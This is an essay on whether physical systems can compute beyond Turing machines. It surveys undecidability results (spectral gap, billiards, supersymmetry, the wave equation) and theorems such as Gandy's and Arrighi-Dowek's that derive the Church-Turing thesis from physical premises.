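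Moore's construction needs unlimited precision. A machine that uses n cells on one side of its head needs positions accurate to about 3⁻ⁿ of the window's width. In a window one metre wide, the 21st digit corresponds to about the width of an atom, so real mirrors could handle perhaps 42 cells in total. A machine with 42 cells and q internal states has at most q × 42 × 2⁴² configurations, or about q × 1.8 × 10¹⁴. If it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never halt. Given enough time, a computer could therefore decide the question for any version of Moore's device with limited precision.

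### Flat tables, fluids and planets

Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that one particle on a bounded flat table with fixed walls is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out the computations of a universal Turing machine. Moore's particle moves in three dimensions, and he had suspected that a flat billiard table would be too simple to compute in this way.

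A beam on a flat table has only one coordinate, so Miranda and Ramos interleave the two halves of the tape into a single number and give each head position its own small interval. The scanned symbol is then no longer always a leading digit. When the head is k cells to the right of its starting place, the symbol is digit 2k + 1. To separate the 0s from the 1s, the wall needs 4ᵏ facets for each symbol, each 3^−(3k+2) wide. For k = 10 and a beam one metre across, that is about a million facets for each symbol, each narrower than a proton. The complete wall has infinitely many facets, whereas Moore needed only finitely many mirrors, although they had to be perfect.

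A table with infinitely many facets could have the answers to the halting problem built into its walls, which would send ball p left or right according to whether program p halts. Miranda and Ramos rule this out by requiring the motion to reproduce the computation step by step, from a starting point that a Turing machine can write down exactly. In their design, a particle that reaches the halting position hits the wall at a right angle and retraces its path for ever. The path is periodic exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a path on such a table is periodic.

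Fluids can compute too. In 2021, Miranda and three colleagues described a flow without viscosity in which no general method can tell whether a floating object will ever reach a certain region (Quanta Magazine, *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability*, 2025). *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) extends this to steady flows of viscous fluids, though only in certain curved three-dimensional spaces.

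These systems are all contrived, and it would be more striking if the stability of planetary orbits were undecidable. The philosopher Matthew Parker argued that it probably is, in the sense that any algorithm working from measurements of the starting state, however accurate they become, fails on a set of starting states with positive volume. The orbits known to be stable fill a positive volume, but that volume has gaps at every scale, so no finite accuracy can confirm that a given starting state is in it. The argument is only suggestive, because it covers just the known stable orbits and the gaps may contain others.

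### The spectral gap

The best-known result of this kind concerns the spectral gap of materials. A quantum system has its lowest possible energy in its ground state, and the spectral gap is the extra energy it needs to reach the next level. The gap determines much of how a material behaves near absolute zero. Physicists usually study it in the limit of an infinitely large sample. A material is gapped if it has a single ground state and the gap stays above some fixed positive value however large the sample becomes. It is gapless if a continuous range of energies begins at the ground state.

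*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a material is gapped or gapless, even if it is certain to be one or the other. The materials in the proof are square grids of identical atoms in which only neighbours interact. The interaction is the same for every neighbouring pair along the rows, and the same for every pair along the columns, so a short table of numbers specifies the whole material. The proof turns the halting problem into a question about such tables, in four steps.

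1. They choose interactions for which the ground state of a row of atoms contains an entire run of a Turing machine. If the run has T stages, the ground state is a superposition in which every stage has amplitude 1/√T. The idea comes from the physicist Richard Feynman.
2. One of the interaction strengths contains the digits of a whole number n. The run begins with a quantum algorithm that reads off these digits and writes them on the tape, and a universal Turing machine then runs on n.
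3. The halting state costs a little extra energy. A single row isn't enough, because the cost shrinks towards zero as the row gets longer. So the atoms also carry a pattern of tiles that fit together only as interlocking squares, with sizes given by the powers of 4, and a copy of the machine runs along one edge of each square. If the machine halts, the number of squares large enough to show it grows with the area, and the total cost grows without limit.
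4. They combine this system with a standard gapless material and give each atom one spare level. The state in which every atom is in its spare level has energy exactly 0. If the machine halts, all other states have energy at least 1, so the material is gapped. If it never halts, the computing part has an energy just below 0, the continuous range of the gapless material starts there, and the combined material is gapless.

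A Turing machine can calculate the energies of any finite sample to any accuracy, because the Hamiltonian of an L by L grid of atoms with d levels each is a matrix with d^(L²) rows. But no program can calculate in general how large a sample has to be before it is representative. If the machine encoded in the Hamiltonian halts after a very long run, samples look gapless until, at some size, a gap of 1 suddenly opens. A computable bound on that size would solve the halting problem, because one could calculate the gap for a sample larger than the bound and learn whether the machine halts. As with Specker's sequence, every approximation is computable, but there is no computable rate of convergence.

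Cubitt and colleagues stress that their models are highly artificial. The atoms need an enormous number of levels, and the theorem doesn't stop physicists from working out the gap of a particular material. It is also unclear how precisely the interactions must be tuned. A later proof covers a chain of atoms, where halting has the reverse effect and closes the gap. In that proof, special marker atoms cut the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the machine, and the energies balance exactly. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) adds a tiny energy penalty ε to each marker. However small ε is, segments beyond a certain length then no longer lower the chain's energy, so a program can determine whether there is a gap by checking every chain up to that length. Nobody can set an interaction with perfect accuracy, so this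 result casts doubt on whether the chain's undecidability would matter for any real material. The original grid may be more stable because its tiling is very rigid, but this is an open question.

The gap can also depend on what happens at the edges of a sample. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, avoided this complication by defining the gap for an infinite system with no edges. They found an algorithm that produces upper limits converging to the true gap. But they proved that these limits have no computable rate of convergence, and that no general algorithm produces lower limits that converge to the gap. If the gap is below some value, a calculation will therefore eventually prove it, but in general no calculation can prove that there is a gap.

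### Supersymmetry and whole-number equations

Undecidable questions also arise in quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics. According to *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything* (2023), Arthur Komar argued in 1964, without technical details, that it is undecidable whether two states of a quantum field can be distinguished on a large scale. Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, gave a short proof that it is also undecidable whether a theory breaks supersymmetry, a hypothetical symmetry between the particles of matter and those that carry forces. In a supersymmetric theory, no state has negative energy. The symmetry is unbroken if some ground state has energy exactly 0, and broken otherwise.

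The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients whose solutions must also be whole numbers. For instance, 3x + 6y = 1 has no solution because the left side is always a multiple of 3. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that for every Turing machine and input there is a Diophantine equation P = 0 that has a solution if and only if the machine halts on that input. So no algorithm can decide which of these equations have solutions.

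Tachikawa considered theories with two spacetime dimensions, which physicists specify by choosing a function W of the fields. A state of zero energy exists if all the derivatives of W can be zero at once. Take fields X₁ to Xₖ, Z₁ to Zₖ and Y, and let

W = Y P(X₁, ..., Xₖ)² + Z₁ sin²(πX₁) + ... + Zₖ sin²(πXₖ).

Tachikawa's formula has 2πi in place of π, apparently by mistake. The derivative with respect to each Z is sin²(πX), which is zero only if the corresponding X is a whole number. The derivative with respect to Y is P², which is zero only if P = 0. When both conditions hold, the derivatives with respect to the Xs are also zero because of the squares. A zero-energy state therefore exists exactly if the equation has a whole-number solution, and supersymmetry breaks exactly if the machine never halts.

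Tachikawa was modest about the result, which he first posted on April Fools' Day. In two dimensions W can be almost any function, so it is easy to encode an equation in it. In the four-dimensional theories that particle physicists normally use, W must be a polynomial of degree at most three, and Tachikawa didn't know whether such a polynomial could encode a Turing machine.

He also described a single theory that breaks supersymmetry if and only if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent. If those axioms are consistent, they can't be used to prove it. This is a different kind of undecidability, because for any single theory some program prints the right answer, even if nobody can prove which program does. The halting problem and its relatives are uncomputable only as infinite families of questions.

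### What the results refute

The super-bold thesis is that a Turing machine can decide every question about a physical system. The results refute it if nature allows unlimited memory in some form, such as positions of unlimited precision, an infinite grid of atoms, or a computer whose owner can keep adding tape for ever. Otherwise, they are theorems about idealised models. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound but have "no implications for humans". Moore disagreed, and physicists do constantly rely on infinite idealisations, for instance when they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. But an idealisation can be useful even if nature contains no undecidable system, and the super-bold thesis is false only if nature contains one.

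None of these results refutes the physical thesis. Moore and the others proved questions undecidable by showing that a system can do whatever a Turing machine does, but to refute the thesis they would have had to show that it can do something a Turing machine can't. Watching Moore's particle never reveals that it will stay out of A for good, so watching it is no better than running the program. Someone who could measure the gap of an infinite grid would learn whether the machine halts, but a laboratory sample is finite, and its gap is computable.

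Tachikawa reports that Ippoliti and Caprara made a similar point in 2021, arguing that the gap theorem's claim of undecidability is meaningless because a computer can handle any finite grid. Tachikawa replied that the calculation is exponentially hard. He is right that it's infeasible for a large sample, and the theorem about the infinite limit is meaningful regardless. But the physical thesis sets no limit on running time, so the computability of finite grids is what matters for it.

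### An argument against a simulated universe

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from undecidability: "our universe is definitely not a simulation". If this is right, the physical thesis fails for the universe as a whole.

Faizal and colleagues assume that a future theory of quantum gravity will be a consistent list of axioms, with mechanical rules of inference, that can express arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any such system has true statements it cannot prove. They hold that some of these statements correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed state of a black hole, and cite the spectral gap and Tachikawa's theorem as signs that undecidability already occurs in physics. They argue that a complete theory therefore needs a further ingredient to certify truths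 no algorithm can reach, and that this ingredient must operate in nature. Since a simulation runs only algorithms, it would leave out that part of reality.

Redden (2025) objected in *Provability vs. Execution* that this confuses what a theory can prove with what a process can do. In the Game of Life, no algorithm can decide for every pattern whether it will ever settle. A computer can still calculate each generation from the last, because the rules don't depend on whether the pattern will settle.

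This objection seems decisive. The Game of Life has a consistent description with finitely many rules, and together with arithmetic it has true but unprovable statements, for instance that a certain pattern never dies out. People still simulate it on ordinary laptops, so unprovable truths don't make a world impossible to simulate. Redden's suggestion that the Church-Turing thesis itself excludes physical hypercomputers is weaker, since that is the point in dispute, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

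The examples from physics don't fill the gap in the argument. The spectral gap theorem concerns infinite samples, and Tachikawa's theorem concerns an infinite family of theories, so neither describes an event that a simulated universe would have to produce but couldn't. Faizal and colleagues also misstate a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's when they write that every sufficiently complex sentence is undecidable. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The sentence "s = s" can be made arbitrarily complex by choosing a long random string for s, yet its proof takes one line. Chaitin showed that a formal theory can't prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain limit.

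Their conclusion would follow if some physical process depended on the answer to an undecidable question. An example would be a lamp that, for any program a user types in, lights after one minute if and only if that program never halts. Faizal and colleagues assume that nature contains something of the sort, but they don't identify such a process.

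## Arguments that the laws of physics imply the thesis

An undecidable question about a simulable system is evidence neither for nor against the physical thesis. A proof that the laws of nature permit only computable processes would give the thesis stronger support. Several theorems have this form, but they all start from assumptions about the physical world and support the thesis only if those assumptions are true.

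### Multiplying matrices

If a system's quantum state is a finite list of amplitudes, then according to quantum theory, multiplying the list by a matrix (a square table of numbers) gives the state one second later. Anyone who knows the matrix can do this multiplication with pencil and paper. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, credit Deutsch with noticing that a Turing machine can therefore simulate any quantum computer, however slowly.

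Take one particle with amplitude u for up and d for down. Suppose that every second u becomes 0.6u − 0.8d and d becomes 0.8u + 0.6d. A particle that starts as up then changes as follows:

| Time | Amplitude for up | Amplitude for down | Probability of finding it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 second | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 2 seconds | −0.28 | 0.96 | 0.9216 |
| 3 seconds | −0.936 | 0.352 | 0.1239 |

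The −0.28 is the sum of two contributions, 0.36 and −0.64, which partly cancel. Quantum theory requires the matrix to be unitary, which means that it keeps the total probability at 1 and that another matrix can reverse its effect.

Most matrices in physics contain irrational numbers such as 1/√2, so the machine has to round. Multiplying two lists of amplitudes by the same unitary matrix leaves the distance between them unchanged, so an early error doesn't grow, whereas in the doubling map it doubles at every step. The errors made at each step only add up, so to keep the total error below one in a million after a thousand steps, the machine needs each step to be accurate to about one in a billion. Chaos therefore doesn't prevent the machine from simulating a quantum system that has a finite list of amplitudes.

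The method is impractically slow for large numbers of particles, but that doesn't matter for the thesis. The argument requires a finite list of amplitudes and a matrix with computable entries. A particle moving along a line fails the first condition because it has infinitely many amplitudes. Deutsch wrote that the question must stay open until physicists better understand "the state space and dynamics of the universe".

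### An operator that solves the halting problem

The textbook postulates of quantum mechanics do not by themselves imply the thesis. They require only that a system's state change unitarily, and *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* (Nielsen, 1997) shows that some unitary operators solve the halting problem.

A single mode of light, meaning light of one definite frequency and shape, can contain any number of photons. Nielsen's operator shuffles these numbers. The mth number x for which program x never halts on input x becomes 2m − 2, and the mth number for which it does halt becomes 2m − 1. If programs 0 and 3 halt and programs 1 and 2 do not, then 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 0, 2 and 3. No two numbers become the same number, and every number is reached, so the operator is unitary. To find out whether program 3 halts, an experimenter would prepare three photons, let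 the operator act and count the photons, with an odd number meaning that the program halts.

The operator needn't work perfectly. If the count were correctly odd or even nine times out of ten, the experimenter could repeat the run and take the majority result. Nielsen also described a measurement that gives 1 on x photons if program x halts and 0 if it doesn't. Paul Dirac had written in a famous textbook that experimenters can, in theory, measure every such quantity. Nielsen concluded that either the Church-Turing thesis needs revising or only some of the operators and measurements in the textbooks are physically possible. He thought the second more likely, and called for an exact account of which ones are possible.

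Ozawa (1998), in *Measurability and Computability*, replied that the halting measurement doesn't conflict with the thesis. Every real instrument has limited accuracy on a limited set of states. For photon numbers below a million, the correct results form a finite table, and an instrument could count the photons and look up the result. Ozawa counts the quantity as measurable because a good enough instrument exists for every finite range. Such instruments do exist, but allowing a different one for each range resembles the trivial version of the physical thesis, in which each case may have its own program. Nielsen's problem concerned a single device that works for every photon number. Ozawa's definition doesn't require such a device, but it also gives no reason why one couldn't exist.

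In Nielsen's last example, an operator rotates the state of a single two-state particle by an angle Ω, whose digits encode the halting problem much as those of Specker's limit do. A particle that starts in the up state ends with amplitude cos Ω for up and sin Ω for down, so an experimenter could estimate Ω from repeated runs. Nielsen set this example aside because even the slightest disturbance changes the angle and spoils the later digits. The photon operator tolerates small errors, so this objection does not apply to it.

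### Gandy's theorem

Gandy had already looked for such reasons in 1980, though for machines without quantum effects. His principles rest on two physical assumptions, Copeland and Shagrir explain: no working part of a machine is smaller than some minimum size, and no influence travels faster than light. In simplified form, the principles are:

1. *Form of description.* The machine passes through a series of separate states, and one fixed rule produces each state from the one before. This excludes chance and continuous change.
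2. *Limitation of hierarchy.* The machine's parts may consist of smaller parts, and those of smaller ones still, but there is a limit to the number of levels. This excludes a machine whose structure becomes ever more deeply nested as it runs.
3. *Unique reassembly.* Each state is an assembly of basic parts, which have a bounded size and come in a bounded number of types. This excludes a machine with unlimited kinds of symbol, such as one that can store any whole number in a single square of tape.
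4. *Local causation.* What happens to each part in one step depends only on a bounded neighbourhood. This excludes the rigid rods of unlimited length and the unlimited signal speeds of Newton's physics.

The principles don't limit the size of the machine or the number of parts that act at once, so they cover far more than Turing's clerk. They cover the Game of Life, for example, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Nine cells that are each on or off can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, so a table with 512 lines gives the complete rule, and a Turing machine can apply it to one cell after another.

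Gandy's proof covers machines whose parts can act on the same region at the same time, so the simulating machine must rebuild each state from overlapping pieces. As in the Game of Life, the simulation is possible because parts of bounded size and finitely many types can form only finitely many kinds of neighbourhood, so the rule fits in a finite table.

Gandy remarked that if anyone significantly weakens one of the principles, every function becomes calculable. He seems to have regarded that as absurd, and so as support for the principles. Copeland and Shagrir find nothing absurd in it, since what a machine can compute always depends on its resources. I side with neither as far as nature is concerned: 

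the remark shows how much the theorem depends on each principle, not whether real machines obey them.

Gandy believed that the principles cover every deterministic machine that moves in discrete steps, but Copeland and Shagrir dispute this. One of their counterexamples comes from Brian Davies, who in 2001 imagined a Newtonian world where matter has no smallest parts. A machine there carries out one step of a program and then builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which does the same for the next step. The machines shrink and speed up so quickly that the endless series fits into a small space and, like the accelerating machine, finishes within a fixed time, such as a minute. If no machine has signalled by then that the program halted, the first one prints "does not halt".

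This device is deterministic in the ordinary sense, because its starting state fixes the result. But when the program never halts, there is no last step before the answer, so there is no previous state from which a rule could produce the final one. Gandy's first principle therefore excludes the device without any argument that it is impossible. Some imaginary computers in curved spacetime fall outside the theorem in the same way.

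In another counterexample, two machines share a tape. One prints only 1s, the other prints only 0s, and the delays between their steps follow an uncomputable pattern. The tape can then encode the answers to the halting problem, although each machine on its own is ordinary.

These examples refute Gandy's claim to have covered every discrete, deterministic machine. They are much weaker evidence against the physical thesis, since one needs matter without atoms and the other has uncomputability built into its laws. Copeland and Shagrir say only that it's an open empirical question whether real physics permits machines that break Gandy's principles.

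The theorem also leaves out analogue devices, which Gandy (1993) addressed in an unpublished manuscript, *On the Impossibility of Using Analogue Machines to Calculate Non-Computable Functions*. Gandy claimed that nobody can design an analogue machine that correctly answers the halting problem for the first J programs without already knowing an upper bound on how long a search takes to find all the halting programs among them. Anyone who knew that bound could run the search on an ordinary computer instead.

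One of Gandy's test cases was a quantum system that Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described. Its spectrum has a sharp line for each program that never halts and a narrow band for each program that does. The later a program appears in a list of the halting programs, the narrower its band. The 100th program's band is about 10⁻³⁰ wide in the system's units. No computable rule gives the resolution a spectrometer needs to distinguish a band from a line for every program.

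Gandy offered the claim as "a challenge", because he thought a proof would need severe restrictions on what counts as an analogue machine. The physicist Tien Kieu, who had proposed a quantum hypercomputer, objected that his device would produce the missing limit as part of its output. Others have disputed that the device would work.

### A quantum version

Arrighi and Dowek wanted premises that physicists would accept and that would also exclude Nielsen's operator. They restated Gandy's idea as a set of assumptions about space instead of machines, and then adapted these to quantum theory:

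- *Homogeneity.* The same law holds at every place and at every time.
- *Bounded density of information.* The state of any finite region is a finite list of amplitudes, so a measurement on it has only finitely many possible results. The amplitudes must also come from a restricted set of numbers, those obtainable by arithmetic from fractions and a few fixed constants such as √2 and i.
- *Bounded speed of information.* There is a time T such that the state of a region after T depends only on the present state of the region and its surroundings up to a distance of 1.
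- *Quiescence.* Outside some finite region, space starts in a standard blank state, and blank space stays blank unless something reaches it.
- *Unitarity.* The whole system changes in a unitary way.

They proved from these premises that a Turing machine can calculate the state of the whole system after T, 2T, 3T and so on, given its initial state.

Without quantum effects, the proof is short. Divide space into cubes with sides of length 1. Each cube has finitely many possible states, and its next state depends on the states of a fixed number of nearby cubes. Since the law is the same everywhere, one finite table gives the next state of any cube, and a Turing machine can use it to compute each step as it does in the Game of Life.

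Quantum theory complicates this because the states of two cubes don't determine their joint state. Suppose two cubes have equal amplitudes for the joint results 00 and 11. Each cube alone then gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the same would be true if the possible joint results were 01 and 10. A table that gives the future of each cube separately would therefore omit the correlations between them.

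To get around this, Arrighi and Dowek used a theorem that Arrighi had proved with Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner. Its construction gives every cube a spare copy, puts the current state into the copies and leaves the original cubes blank. Then, for one cube after another, it undoes one time step on the originals, swaps the cube with its copy, and redoes the time step. Each redo cancels the undo for the next cube, so the net effect is to undo a step on blank space, which changes nothing, then load the whole state into the originals and evolve it by one step.

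This detour helps because each operation is local. Influence travels only a bounded distance, so undoing and redoing a step cancel out everywhere except near the swapped cube. Each operation is therefore multiplication by a finite matrix, which is the same for every cube by homogeneity. Only finitely many cubes are not blank, so a Turing machine can calculate each time step with finitely many multiplications like those for the two-state particle.

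Arrighi and Dowek also showed that if any premise is dropped, an invented law or starting state can solve the halting problem:

| Missing premise | What could then happen |
|---|---|
| Same law everywhere | Cube number i flips a symbol exactly if program i halts |
| Same law at all times | Every cube flips its symbol at step i exactly if program i halts |
| Bounded density | One cube holds any whole number i and in one step replaces it with a number that reveals whether program i halts |
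| Bounded speed | A symbol at the end of a row of i marks flips exactly if program i halts, so it responds to the whole row at once |
| Quiescence | The starting state already contains the answers |
| Unitarity | Two cubes i places apart each produce a fair coin flip, and the two flips are correlated exactly if program i halts |

In the last case, neither cube's own behaviour depends on anything far away, so the law satisfies the speed limit as the premise states it. But an experimenter who compares many pairs of flips can still learn whether program i halts.

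The bounded density premise excludes Nielsen's photon operator, because a single mode of light in a box can hold any number of photons and so has infinitely many distinguishable states. If the number of photons were instead stored as digits in a row of cubes, the operator would violate the speed limit, because its answer can depend on every digit, however long the row, and has to appear after one step. Spreading the work over many steps would not help, because the theorem shows that any such process is computable. The rotation by Ω violates a different part of the density premise, the restriction on which numbers may appear.

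The invented laws show that none of the premises is a technicality, so each has to be checked against physics. They don't show that the thesis needs every premise in full. If the law varied from place to place in a computable way, for example, a program could take the variation into account.

### Whether the premises hold

The premises about homogeneity and speed are well supported. Physicists have found no place or time where the basic laws differ, and in relativity no signal travels faster than light. Entanglement respects this limit because the particles' correlated results can't carry a message. Unitarity is a little harder to judge, since every real object interacts with its surroundings and so doesn't evolve unitarily by itself. But physicists can treat the object and its surroundings as one larger system that evolves unitarily, as Deutsch did in his argument for perfect simulation.

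The weakest assumption is bounded density, which is false in ordinary quantum mechanics for a particle on a line, and for light and all other fields, since a field has infinitely many variables in any region, however small. Some writers have proposed changing or reformulating quantum theory to remove the problem. *Computable Functions, the Church-Turing Thesis and the Quantum Measurement Problem* (2004) suggests a limit on how finely nature distinguishes quantum states. Stannett (2008), in *The Computational Status of Physics*, describes a particle's motion as a finite series of hops with no movement in between, and says that this restricts hypercomputation without ruling it out.

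The best physical reason to believe in bounded density is the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. In the form that Deutsch used, a system enclosed by a surface of area A has at most

N = exp(Ac³/4ħG)

distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light and G is Newton's constant of gravitation. For a sphere with a radius of one metre, A is about 12.6 square metres and the exponent is about 1.2 × 10⁷⁰. The sphere can therefore hold at most about 1.7 × 10⁷⁰ bits of information. A closely related version uses the radius R and the energy E, and limits the number of states to exp(2πRE/ħc). For one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, this gives about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits. This version suits the physical thesis well, because the thesis covers systems of bounded size and energy.

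The usual argument for the bound relies on the theory that a black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area. If an object had too many possible states, dropping it into a black hole would destroy more entropy than the black hole gained, violating the second law of thermodynamics. The argument is persuasive, but nobody has tested the theory directly, and Deutsch used the bound only on the condition that the theory is "trustworthy".

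Even if the bound is correct, it doesn't quite supply the premise that Arrighi and Dowek need. A finite number of states doesn't guarantee that the entries of the matrix are computable, as the rotation by Ω shows. The theorem also assumes that cubes combine freely, so that their information adds up, whereas the bound grows with surface area. If each cube were full to its limit, a block of ten by ten by ten cubes would hold a thousand times as much information as one cube but have only a hundred times the surface, so it would exceed its own limit. And the theorem assumes a fixed, flat space, while the bound comes from gravity, which bends space.

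Arrighi and Dowek asked whether bounded density is compatible with modern physics, and whether space can be divided into such pieces without making some directions special. Their result and Gandy's are conditional theorems, not derivations of the thesis from known physics. Relativistic quantum theory satisfies the speed limit but not bounded density, and the argument for bounded density comes from gravity, for which there is no complete quantum theory. To derive the thesis from the theories physicists use, one would have to prove that a machine can truncate infinite lists of amplitudes with an error it can calculate.

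## Classical equations with uncomputable solutions

Classical systems can also take infinitely many numbers to describe. A sound wave has a pressure at every point of space, so a program that simulates it must approximate it with finitely many numbers and calculate the resulting error. Pour-El and Richards (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, described a wave for which no program can do this. The wave starts in a computable state and later has an uncomputable height at a definite place and time. It obeys one of the simplest equations in physics and has become the best-known mathematical challenge to the physical thesis.

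### A wave that converges on a point

Let u be the height of the wave, in units where waves travel at speed 1. The wave equation is

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z².

Suppose the wave starts at rest, with a height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from a centre. Then the product w = ru obeys the equation for a wave on a string, ∂²w/∂t² = ∂²w/∂r². A string wave that starts at rest splits into two half-sized copies, which move in opposite directions without changing shape. Let F(s) = s f(s), with F(−s) = −F(s) so that w stays zero at the centre. Then

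w(r, t) = ½F(t + r) − ½F(t − r).

Dividing by r gives u. As r shrinks to 0, the result becomes the slope of F at t. The slope of s f(s) is f(s) + s f′(s), where f′ is the slope of f, so the height at the centre is

u(0, t) = f(t) + t f′(t).

Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions*, derive the same formula from the general solution in three dimensions. The slope appears in the formula because a whole spherical shell of the wave reaches the centre at once. On a string, the later height is the average of two starting heights, so a program can compute it.

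It is therefore enough to find a computable f whose slope at r = 1 is uncomputable. In 1971 the logician John Myhill had constructed a computable function with a continuous but uncomputable derivative. A version of the idea uses the list h(0), h(1), h(2), ... of halting programs from Specker's sequence. Let f(r) be the sum, over all n, of the ripples

2^−(h(n)+1) × sin(2ⁿ(r − 1)) / 2ⁿ.

Ripple n is never higher than 2⁻ⁿ, so a program can compute f to any accuracy by adding up enough ripples. But at r = 1 the slope of ripple n is 2^−(h(n)+1), however low the ripple is. These slopes add up to Specker's limit x, which is uncomputable. Every ripple is zero at r = 1, so f(1) = 0 and the height at the centre at time 1 is exactly x. (To avoid complications at the centre and far away, one can multiply f by a smooth function that is 1 near r = 1 and 0 in both those places.)

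Suppose program 0 halts but appears in the list only as h(100). Its ripple is about 4 × 10⁻³¹ high and has a wavelength of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, yet it adds 1/2 to the later height at the centre. A program can ignore this ripple when computing f to thirty decimal places but not when computing the later wave, and no program can determine in general whether such a ripple is still to come.

Pour-El and Zhong (1997), in *The Wave Equation with Computable Initial Data*, showed that a wave with a computable start can be uncomputable around every point of a region of space and time, not just at one point. Boche and Pohl proved that no program halts on exactly the starting states that lead to an uncomputable height, and that none halts on exactly the harmless ones, so software cannot reliably warn its users. Multiplying f by a computable number λ changes the height at the centre to λx, which is computable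 only if λ is 0. A program that halted on exactly the harmless states would therefore have to confirm that λ is 0, which is impossible because no finite approximation to λ can exclude a tiny positive value.

### What counts as a small error

Pitowsky replied that the starting data are artificial and that real measurements have finite accuracy. Neither point is decisive on its own, because the thesis covers every finite system that the laws allow, including contrived ones, and requires a single program that works for every accuracy. But both points become stronger when we examine what it means to know the starting state approximately.

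Adding the ripple ε sin((r − 1)/ε) to any starting wave changes its height by at most ε but changes its slope at r = 1 by 1. So two waves can start within a billionth of each other everywhere and still differ by 1 at the centre a moment later. Pour-El and Richards traced the uncomputable solutions to this sensitivity. According to their general theorem, which *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* states in full, a linear evolution of a suitable kind preserves computability if and only if it is bounded, meaning that it never enlarges an error by more than some fixed factor. The heat equation's evolution is bounded because heat flow smooths ripples out. The wave equation's is not bounded if errors are measured by their greatest height.

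That is only one way to measure the size of an error. Another measure, or norm, is the energy norm, which uses the error's energy and so depends on its slope and speed. The wave equation conserves energy, so an error that is small in this norm stays equally small. Pour-El and Richards also proved that a wave with computable starting data stays computable in the energy norm.

This theorem doesn't apply to their counterexample because its starting state isn't computable in the energy norm. Ripple n carries energy roughly proportional to 4^−(h(n)+1), however low the ripple is. To describe f to a stated accuracy in energy, a program would have to determine which low-numbered programs have yet to halt. The same thing can happen without any motion. *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (2026) proves that, for some computable values on the edge of a disc, the smoothest way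 of filling in the disc has a finite but uncomputable energy.

In 2002, Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong asked whether a machine can turn approximations to any starting state, computable or not, into approximations to the later state, as the physical thesis requires. They proved that it can if accuracy is measured in energy, and also if the starting data include the slopes. In the second case, the machine inserts f′(1) into the formula. That result is limited because the machine needs slopes at the start but outputs only heights at the end.

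A bound on how sharply the wave bends would also help. If the slope of f changes by at most K per unit of length, then (f(1 + d) − f(1))/d is within Kd/2 of f′(1), so a program can choose d small enough for the required accuracy. *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems* (2013) uses bounds of this kind to prove that waves in a box are computable, under suitable conditions at the walls.

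Which norm is right for physics depends on what instruments measure. The greatest-height norm would suit an instrument that reads the height at a single point at a single instant. The energy norm largely ignores such readings: a spike of height 1 and radius a has an energy proportional to a, so it counts as a tiny error if it is narrow enough. Real instruments have some width and take some time to respond, so they report averages. Suppose a gauge at the centre averages the height from time 1 − τ to time 1 + τ. The height there is the rate of change of t f(t), so the gauge reads

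[(1 + τ) f(1 + τ) − (1 − τ) f(1 − τ)] / 2τ.

The slope no longer appears. Given the starting heights to within δ, a program can predict the reading to within δ/τ, so it can simulate any gauge whose response time is known. Faster gauges give readings closer to x, but no computable rule gives the speed needed for a given accuracy. An experimenter hoping to solve the halting problem this way would be in the same position as the one with Gandy's spectrometer.

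The experimenter also could not prepare the wave precisely enough. Braverman and Cook argue that a system threatens the thesis about computing devices only if it is robust, meaning that small disturbances to its starting state usually leave the answer unchanged. The wave is not robust, because a ripple too small to see can change the result by 1.

Real waves also cannot have arbitrarily fine ripples. Sound in air cannot have a wavelength much shorter than the distance molecules travel between collisions. If r is in metres, a single photon with the wavelength of ripple 100 would carry about 40 kilojoules. So Pitowsky was right that f is artificial, but the better reason is that f relies on the wave equation at scales where the equation is false. With finite instruments, the wave equation itself is not a counterexample to the thesis.

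### Bodies flung to infinity

Programs usually simulate planets by advancing their motion in small steps. If the bodies never come closer together than some distance d, the force on each changes at a limited rate from place to place, and an error in the starting data grows by a factor of at most e^(Kt) in time t. A program can calculate K from the masses and d, so it can work out the accuracy it needs. If d isn't known in advance, the program can repeat the calculation with ever smaller errors until it can prove that the bodies stayed apart.

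This search ends for every starting state in which the bodies stay apart, but it may not end otherwise. In Newton's theory, point masses can come arbitrarily close and so release unlimited energy. In 1992 Zhihong Xia proved that five of them can escape to infinity in a finite time without ever colliding. Four of the bodies orbit in two separate pairs, and the fifth moves back and forth between the pairs along a line. On each visit, a pair tightens its orbit and gives up energy, which drives the pairs further apart and speeds up the fifth body. The duration of the trips shrinks so quickly that the fifth body completes infinitely many in a finite time.

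A system that goes through infinitely many steps in a finite time resembles the accelerating machine. In 2006 Warren Smith used this resemblance to outline a proof that no Turing machine can simulate point masses under Newton's laws. He also argued that a Turing machine can simulate them under more realistic laws that include some effects of relativity. If his outline is sound, the thesis is false in a world of Newtonian point masses.

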